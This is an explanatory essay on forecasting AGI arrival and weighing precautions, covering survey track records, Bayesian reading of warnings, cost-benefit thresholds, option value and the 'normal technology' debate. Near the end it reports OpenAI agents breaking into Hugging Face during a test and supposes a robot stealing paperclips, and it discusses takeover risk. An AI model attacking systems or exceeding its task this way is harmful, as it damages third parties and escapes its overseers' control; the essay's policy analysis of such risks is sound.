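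AI researchers predicted AI progress well in 2016 and badly in 2022. Alexander compared their median dates for when AI would gain 32 abilities, such as writing a high-school history essay, with what had happened by 2023. In the 2016 survey, six of the dates he could grade were too early and six were too late. In the 2022 survey, all nine of the dates he could grade were too late. AI already had some of those nine abilities when the researchers answered. They expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten top players in 2019. They expected five other abilities to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT had them three months after the survey.

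He suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current date is. Between the two surveys, the median date moved three years later. All the dates would have moved six years later if everyone chose this way, and would have stayed the same if nobody did and there was no news.

People who follow AI closely did better when they forecast only a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most with some professional or academic experience in AI.

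| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

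The survey's respondents underestimated revenue by nearly half, even though half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with the right one, the growth rates many of them used would have produced a forecast of at most about $19 billion. They also overestimated, by a factor of more than three, how many Americans would name technology as the country's main problem.

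Individual forecasters sometimes do much better than groups. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a description of the next five years of AI that turned out mostly right, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Some things even happened earlier than he predicted. For example, he expected AI to beat humans at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in 2022. But Alexander, the blog's author, was working with Kokotajlo by the time he wrote this. And if hundreds of people had written such descriptions, one might have been mostly right by luck.

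Given this record, Nora has reason to widen her range in both directions, but not to assume that experts always exaggerate, especially about test scores. Claims that AI will soon transform a whole occupation have a worse record and deserve more doubt than claims about what a model will be able to do.

### Warnings from people with something to gain

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks predictions of imminent AGI mainly help AI companies raise money. *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* repeats his earlier complaint that such scenarios are "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic. Bayes' rule, the rule for updating odds applied earlier to Nora's forecast, shows how much this suspicion should matter. A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that people are more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't.

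Suppose Nora thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious danger from AI, which is odds of 1 to 4. An AI company then warns of this danger. She thinks there was a 90% chance the company would give the warning if the danger were real, and a 75% chance if it weren't, because warnings make its products sound powerful. The warning is therefore 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Her odds become 1.2 to 4, or about 23%, so she is right to take little notice of the warning.

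She would be wrong to lower her estimate, though. The company's warning is still evidence of the danger, although a motive to exaggerate makes it weak evidence. It would count against the danger only if companies were more likely to warn when there was none, perhaps because a real danger would make them secretive.

Now suppose one of the company's employees resigns to give the same warning and expects to lose a lot of money. Nora thinks there is a 3% chance that he would do so if the danger were real and a 1% chance if it weren't. That triples her odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. His sacrifice is good evidence that he believes the warning, but she doesn't put the 1% at zero because sincere people can be wrong.

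When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement that would have stopped him from criticizing the company, risking about $2 million in shares. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* reports that OpenAI let him keep the shares after a public outcry. He didn't know that would happen when he refused, so his decision is still evidence that he was sincere. He risked less with his later warnings, since he now runs an organization known for its forecasts.

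The example of the employee works only if Nora had that particular person in mind beforehand. At a company with 1,000 employees like him, she should expect about 30 such resignations if the danger is real and about 10 if it isn't. She would almost certainly read about at least one in either case, so she would learn very little from a single news story and much more from the number of people who had left.

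Bayes' rule also applies to Mowshowitz's complaint that people shouldn't have needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace. If the companies would make such claims almost regardless of the truth, the claims were weak evidence, and people were right to wait for a source with less to gain.

METR isn't fully independent either, since it can work inside Anthropic only with the company's permission. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence the company redacted from METR's report was proprietary and could have helped competitors. That reason would apply whether the evidence was strong or weak, so the redaction doesn't show that METR was wrong.

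A warning is harder to dismiss as marketing when the person giving it wants the work to stop. In November, Christiano, speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. He also called for a pause. A board member of OpenAI has little obvious reason to say this unless he believes it. But his view is unusual even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect such dangers to be a few years away.

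People who share many of these worries also discount AI companies' predictions. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%, though it gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all.

Skeptics have interests too. Marcus has written books and a newsletter criticizing the AI industry, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has founded a company to develop a different kind of AI. Nora should discount their statements in the same way, by asking how likely they would be to say the same thing if they were wrong.

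### The skeptics' case

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, but not through large language models. These models learn mainly by predicting text, and he argues that they don't understand the physical world well enough to plan in it.

He has also argued that their errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake it can't recover from, it will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

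The argument is sound if the error rate stays the same, but models can learn to catch their own mistakes. If the rate of unrecovered errors falls to 0.1%, the model will finish the 500-step task 61% of the time. The growth in METR's time horizons is what one would expect if that rate had been falling. That growth isn't evidence against LeCun's point about the physical world, because METR's tasks are done on a computer.

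Other skeptics doubt that companies can keep improving AI by using more computing power. The Effective Altruism Forum post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. He estimated that reinforcement learning would need a million times the total training computation xAI used for its Grok 4 model to produce a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next. The post also cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

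Ord's estimate is a good reason to doubt that companies can succeed just by doing more of the same. It is weaker evidence about new methods, and METR found that scores for Anthropic's models rose faster after October 2025. One commenter replied that an expert who answers "unlikely" in the survey may still put the chance above 10%. Another pointed out that people use the word for very different probabilities, so the survey's 76% can't be turned into a forecast.

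The post also argues that predictions of the end of the world have never come true. That is a reason to be wary of the people who make them. But nobody would be alive to count a correct prediction of human extinction, so the count would be zero no matter how large the risk was.

Marcus granted that the scenario in *AI 2027* was conceivable, but objected that the future was far more likely to turn out differently. This is true of any detailed scenario. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening. But AGI could arrive in other ways, so it is more likely than any single scenario in which it arrives.

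In November 2025 Marcus took the group's later dates as confirmation and declared that AGI would not arrive during Trump's second term. That term ends in January 2029, so he may be right. But the group has since moved its dates earlier again, and if he counts its first revision as evidence, he should count this one too.

The best skeptical evidence is Naam's data from inside the companies. The length of real research tasks that AI completes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He thinks this is because benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. He acknowledges a gap in his case, since Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

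METR's report from inside Anthropic doesn't refute him, since it measured acceleration by scores on well-specified tests. They could both be right if AI is improving at an accelerating rate on well-specified tasks while messy ones hold research back. Suppose programming takes 40% of the time in a research project, and AI makes programming twice as fast. The project then takes 80% of the original time, so research speeds up by only a quarter.

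There is little direct evidence of how AI affects real work. In METR's randomized trial of early 2025 tools, experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI. Anthropic's technical staff later estimated that AI doubled their coding speed, but that was the median of their own impressions, and AI Futures Project thinks the gain for research as a whole would be much smaller. Nora would learn more from a new randomized trial, with current models and the kind of work AI researchers do, than from another forecast.

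### How much doubt is reasonable

Given the evidence, a person can reasonably have strong doubts that AGI will arrive in the next year or so. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If Nora takes the midpoint of 50%, gives it a tenth of the weight, and gives the rest to everyone else's views, which she thinks average 1%, she gets about 6%. Someone who finds the group more credible could reasonably get several times that.

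Near-certainty that AGI won't arrive in the next decade or two is much harder to justify. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave forecasts that imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, on a demanding definition. To get below 1%, Nora would have to give that expert less than a twentieth of the weight, even if everyone else put the chance at zero. LeCun and the Effective Altruism Forum post both express doubts about the current boom, but neither claims that AGI is impossible.

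Confident believers face the same problem. If Nora wanted to be 99% sure of AGI by 2030, she could give at most 2% of the total weight to experts who put the probability at 50%, even if all the other experts were certain AGI would arrive by then.

Her actual estimate, 40% by 2035, is well within the range that the evidence allows, and so is 10%. To justify an estimate of 1%, she would need a specific reason to think that most of the experts are wrong, and their disagreement with one another isn't such a reason.

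## When it is reasonable to wait

Nora can settle on a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 and still not know what to do. She also has to consider how much AGI would harm her, how much of that harm each precaution would prevent, and whether she would lose anything by deciding later.

### The action threshold

A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the event (p), multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent (L), is greater than the precaution's cost (C):

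p × L > C

The threshold for taking a precaution, meaning the lowest probability of a loss at which it makes sense to act, is the precaution's cost divided by the size of the loss. If a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $100, the threshold is 1%.

Nora thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI and a one-in-four chance that she would lose her job if it arrived, so her overall chance of losing it this way is 10%. Suppose she could spend an evening, which she values at $50, updating her résumé and calling old colleagues. If she did lose her job, this would get her a new one two weeks sooner and save her $2,000 in lost pay. She should spend the evening this way if her chance of losing her job is above 2.5%, which it is if she gives AGI more than a 10% chance.

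Suppose a payroll worker thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI, and that AGI would give her a 25% chance of losing her job. Retraining as a nurse would cost her $60,000 in fees and lost wages, and could prevent at most the $200,000 loss she fears. Retraining therefore makes sense only if her chance of losing the job is above 30%. Her chance is now 10%, and would rise to only 25% if she became certain of AGI, so she should stay in payroll in either case. But if she thinks AGI would eliminate nine in ten payroll jobs, the same 40% forecast gives her a 36% chance of losing hers, and she should retrain. A better forecast of AGI wouldn't help her decide which view of payroll is right.

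The rule treats every dollar as equally important, which is wrong when a loss would ruin someone. People sensibly pay more to insure their houses than they expect to lose in fires. For the same reason, Nora might sensibly retrain at a probability somewhat below 30%.

If a national program aims to make a disaster less likely instead of softening its effects, p is the amount by which it lowers the probability. American agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million when they write safety rules, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. For 340 million people, that comes to $3.4 quadrillion. A $100 billion AI safety program would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. That threshold is very low, but it would be hard to show that a particular program had met it.

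### What one person can do and what a state can do

The same program would cost about $300 per American. If it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would be worth $1,000 to each of them. But if Nora alone contributed $300, she would gain only about three ten-thousandths of a cent in benefit. She can reasonably keep her money and still vote for a tax that everyone, including her, has to pay.

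A government can't use her excuse, because it can collect the whole $100 billion and the program's full effect depends on its decision. If millions of people each do nothing because their own effect is tiny, the state has a reason to act, as it does on flood defenses.

Whether it is reasonable to wait depends on how much influence someone has. A senator with the deciding vote on a bill, or an engineer who can hold up the release of a dangerous model, is in a very different position from Nora. A small country without a leading AI company may be closer to hers, at least in its ability to prevent a catastrophe, though it can still protect its own hospitals and power grid.

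States also have a reason for restraint that Nora doesn't have. She bears most of the loss herself if she retrains because of a bad forecast, but a government that bans a product because of one also harms people who never believed the forecast.

### How much to spend on a 1% risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the response to COVID-19. Americans in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount to spend on COVID-19.

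If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person. This is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk to themselves. They should pay less if spending would remove only part of it, and more if they also care about future generations.

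Jones then builds a model to find the best level of spending. His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives all at once after ten years. Half of that risk remains however much is spent, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best level is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including risks between 0 and 2%. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly where the risk was small and hard to reduce.

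These results look far too high, judging by Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, but lowering everyone's risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The likely cause is mismatched units. The March 2025 draft seems to measure the value of a life in single years of consumption but spending in ten-year blocks.

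Without that mismatch, people in the main case who cared only about themselves would instead spend nothing. The first 1% of a year's GDP would cost each person $850 and lower the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, which is worth about $350. The initial risk would have to be at least about 2.5% for this first spending to be worth its cost. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but these estimates were not limited to the next ten years.

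The first dollars spent might also reduce the risk much more than the model assumes. In the model, spending 1% of American GDP, about $290 billion, removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk. Suppose the first $1 billion, about $3 per person, paid for better tests and security at the leading companies and lowered the risk from 1% to 0.999%. That would be worth $100 to each person. So the case for spending something can be strong even if the case for spending 8% of GDP is not, but it depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

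In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

People often object that such calculations can justify anything. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening and would prevent ten quadrillion future people from being born. If each of those lives is worth $10 million, removing the risk is worth $100 trillion, more than three times American GDP. Someone could use the same argument to justify spending that much on a defense against aliens.

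This is a good objection to giving full weight to vast numbers of possible people. It is much weaker if we count only people now alive. Removing the same one-in-a-billion risk would then be worth $3.4 million to the whole United States, enough to fund a small research group. Even in Jones's model, which seems to overstate the benefits, the best amount to spend is zero when the risk is 0.1% and his other main assumptions hold.

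Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base policy on the claim that the far future matters enormously, because that claim implies that people today should accept extreme sacrifices to protect the future. But they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, thinks the risk of extinction from AI is tiny. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he compared it to the chance that aliens will land tomorrow. If his estimate is correct, he is right not to worry. But someone who puts the risk at 1% can't call it tiny, because an American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is also about 1%.

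Sometimes the tiny number is the action's effect on the risk, rather than the risk itself. The risk could be 5%, and a conference about it might lower that risk by one part in a trillion, or raise it by as much if someone there got a dangerous idea. When nobody can tell whether an action would help or harm, multiplying its effect by an enormous loss doesn't give a reason to take it.

### Waiting for better information

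Besides retraining now or never, Nora could wait a year. Suppose she thinks there is a 36% chance that AI will eliminate her job, as in the earlier case where retraining was worthwhile. Retraining now costs $60,000 and has an expected benefit of $72,000 (0.36 × $200,000), so she gains $12,000 on average.

Now suppose that in a year she will know for certain whether her job is going to disappear, and that retraining will work just as well then. If she waits, there is a 64% chance that she won't need to retrain and will keep her $60,000, and a 36% chance that she will retrain and be $140,000 better off than if she hadn't. Waiting is therefore worth $50,400 on average, or $38,400 more than retraining now. That difference is the option value of waiting, which exists because she can't get her money and time back if she retrains and AI doesn't eliminate her job.

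Waiting is no longer the better choice if the warning comes too late. Nursing takes years to learn, so if Nora begins after payroll jobs start to disappear, retraining might prevent only $80,000 of her loss. Waiting is then worth only $7,200 (0.36 × $20,000), so she should retrain now. With these figures, waiting is better only if retraining late would still prevent more than about $93,000 of the loss.

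Governments face the same problem. In early 2025 astronomers estimated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It made sense to take more measurements before doing anything expensive, because the measurements would settle the question years before any impact. They soon ruled the impact out. But if a law on AI takes two years to write and bring into force, and clear evidence of danger arrives one year before a disaster, a government that waits for the evidence before starting will have its law a year after the disaster.

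Officials can make waiting safer by reducing the time they need to respond. If they hire inspectors and draft emergency rules now, they may be able to act within three months of a warning instead of two years. They can make these preparations without deciding whether the rules will ever be needed.

Option value can also be a reason to delay AI itself. A company can't take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so releasing one is harder to undo than passing a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that adopting a transformative technology later can be best if its harms are irreversible.

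In an earlier paper, Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for AI that raises growth to 10% a year. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends Jones's model by letting people pause AI and work on safety before they deploy it. It also allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. People can therefore appeal to option value to justify delaying either regulation or deployment, and the argument is stronger for whichever would be harder to reverse.

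### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that waiting can't solve. When a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses, laws and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city planner in 1910 could easily have left more room for trams, but had little way of knowing what cars would do to cities.

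In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that rules made early, when people still know little about AI, can lock in categories that later make no sense. For example, a law might call all AI in insurance "high-risk", even though one program decides claims and another only reads text from scanned forms.

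The AI Futures Project, which disagrees with them about much else, emphasizes the harm of starting late. Its examples include antibiotics, which doctors prescribed so freely that some bacteria now resist almost all of them, and housing, which big cities failed to build for decades. But these examples come from hindsight, and nobody keeps a similar list of early precautions that turned out to be pointless, so they can't show how often acting early is worth it.

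Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. A legislature could pass an AI law that expires after three years unless members renew it. Or it could first require companies to report accidents, and decide later which products to restrict. This works only if mistakes show up while people can still correct them.

### The debate over "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They take seriously risks such as mass surveillance, job losses in particular occupations and greater inequality. But they call the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals speculative, meaning that research may yet show it to be zero.

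Narayanan and Kapoor also reject using expected losses to make AI policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds exactly, but forecasters can do neither for AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turned out to be wrong. They call their overall strategy resilience, which means limiting the damage from shocks wherever they come from.

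Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to fund research on risks, hire technical experts, build early warning systems and protect whistleblowers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they also call for better screening of synthetic biology orders and security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. They admit that the United States is bad at this kind of work, which requires many agencies to cooperate. If governments don't do it, they may later impose harsher and less effective measures.

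The AI Futures Project denies that anyone can separate speculative risks from ordinary ones in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor gave nuclear war as an example of a risk that isn't speculative, but forecasters disagree about its likelihood too. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one.

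The AI Futures Project also objects that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if there were none. On March 3, 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of COVID-19. "Growthers" extended the curve of cases and expected a disaster. "Base-raters" thought that the world seldom changes so quickly, even if they couldn't say why the curve would bend. The growthers were right, and waiting for certainty would have meant waiting until the pandemic had arrived. The project acknowledges that other alarms came to nothing, perhaps including the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, and asks only that people act on their best estimate.

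Narayanan and Kapoor are right that estimates which differ a hundredfold can't settle a close decision, but many decisions aren't close. If credible estimates of a risk run from 0.1% to 10%, a precaution worth taking at 0.01% is justified whichever estimate is right, and one worth taking only at 50% or more isn't justified by any of them. The dispute over probabilities matters only for actions with thresholds inside the range, which probably include a long pause but not a rule that companies must report accidents.

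The two sides also disagree about whether society can learn from its mistakes. In his account of the normal-technology view, the journalist Derek Thompson notes that American meatpacking and coal mining were dangerous before regulation caught up. People could learn from accidents in those industries because each one harmed a limited number of people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same with AI. If a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them, it would fail an early test, and its makers would redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

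The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives each side some support. People found out what OpenAI's agents had done and contained them, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But the agents attacked a real company during a test, so testing isn't necessarily harmless. People can learn from an accident only if enough of them survive it, which is why the AI Futures Project doesn't want to rely on learning from accidents with systems far more capable than people.

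*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this does not make it similar to earlier technologies. It says Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be right, because the more unusual AI is, the more important it becomes not to slow down those who defend against attacks.

People from both sides of the debate wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in November 2025. They agreed that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should check models during and after training, and that AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agreed that governments should watch for rapid AI progress that companies keep secret. Their agreement is good evidence that these steps don't have to wait until the debate is settled.

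Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that their normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within the next decade. Strong AGI means AI that can do virtually everything people can do at least as well. In September 2026, Narayanan didn't think that Anthropic's figures on automated research showed an intelligence explosion was near. But he said that fully automated self-improvement, with no human checks, was arguably a better target for regulation than the computing power used to train a model. A government could write such a rule now and have it apply only when a company tried to remove people from the process.

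### Whether people already know enough

Some politicians and researchers think waiting is no longer reasonable. Geoffrey Hinton has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development without waiting for 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Some campaigners for a pause say that people have known enough about timelines for at least two years. They think a good policy should make sense whether AGI arrives in three years or fifteen, so one that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile.

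They also complain that people abandon good projects because of a median forecast date for AGI. Suppose a project would do ten units of good if it finished in 2029, and there is a 50% chance that AGI will make it useless before then. Its expected value is five units. A quicker project that would do three units of good and has a 90% chance of finishing in time has an expected value of 2.7. The slower project has the higher expected value, even though there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive first.

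This argument works well for measures that impose little burden, such as having companies report accidents, which would be useful whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2045. It works less well for a pause, because a pause also delays useful products and research. A pause that begins today gives up one year of safe progress if dangerous models are a year away, and 20 years if they are 20 years away. Supporters can reply that nobody will recognize the last safe year until it is over, but the date still matters even if it is uncertain.

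Better forecasts can also persuade people who aren't yet convinced. An official with fifty other problems may need evidence that problems from AI are near, though a campaigner who has worried about AI for ten years may not.

### The harm of acting on a wrong forecast

Governments have overreacted to new technology before. Narayanan and Kapoor cite encryption software, which American officials feared would help criminals hide their messages. The government restricted exports of the software, proposed backdoors into private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released it. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized sharing any information about bomb-making online.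 Congress eventually passed a narrower version, aimed at people who knowingly help someone commit a crime.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls government action extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has shown that a harm is real, puts the burden on people who wouldn't directly cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An action with more of these features needs a stronger justification. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The AI Futures Project asks whether Narayanan and Kapoor's own concern about AI and discrimination would pass that test.

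Restrictions on AI could also make some dangers worse. If only a few companies may build powerful models, more businesses will depend on the same ones, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can use it against every business that relies on that model. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also think restrictions would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because competitors catch up quickly. But a few months could be valuable if hospitals and software companies used them to fix weaknesses. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't want to ban freely available models while leaving the big companies unrestricted, and that most serious proposals concern those companies or treaties between countries.

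Delay can also lead to more deaths if AI would have improved medicine. In his earlier paper, Jones found that people should accept relatively large risks from AI if it would also reduce mortality. If AI could prevent one in ten of the roughly three million deaths in the United States each year, a year's delay would mean 300,000 more deaths, or about 0.09% of the population. If we count only those deaths, the delay is worth it when it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.09 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of safety work would reduce that chance from 10% to 9% should therefore accept the delay, while someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should not, even if the extra year would cut it in half.
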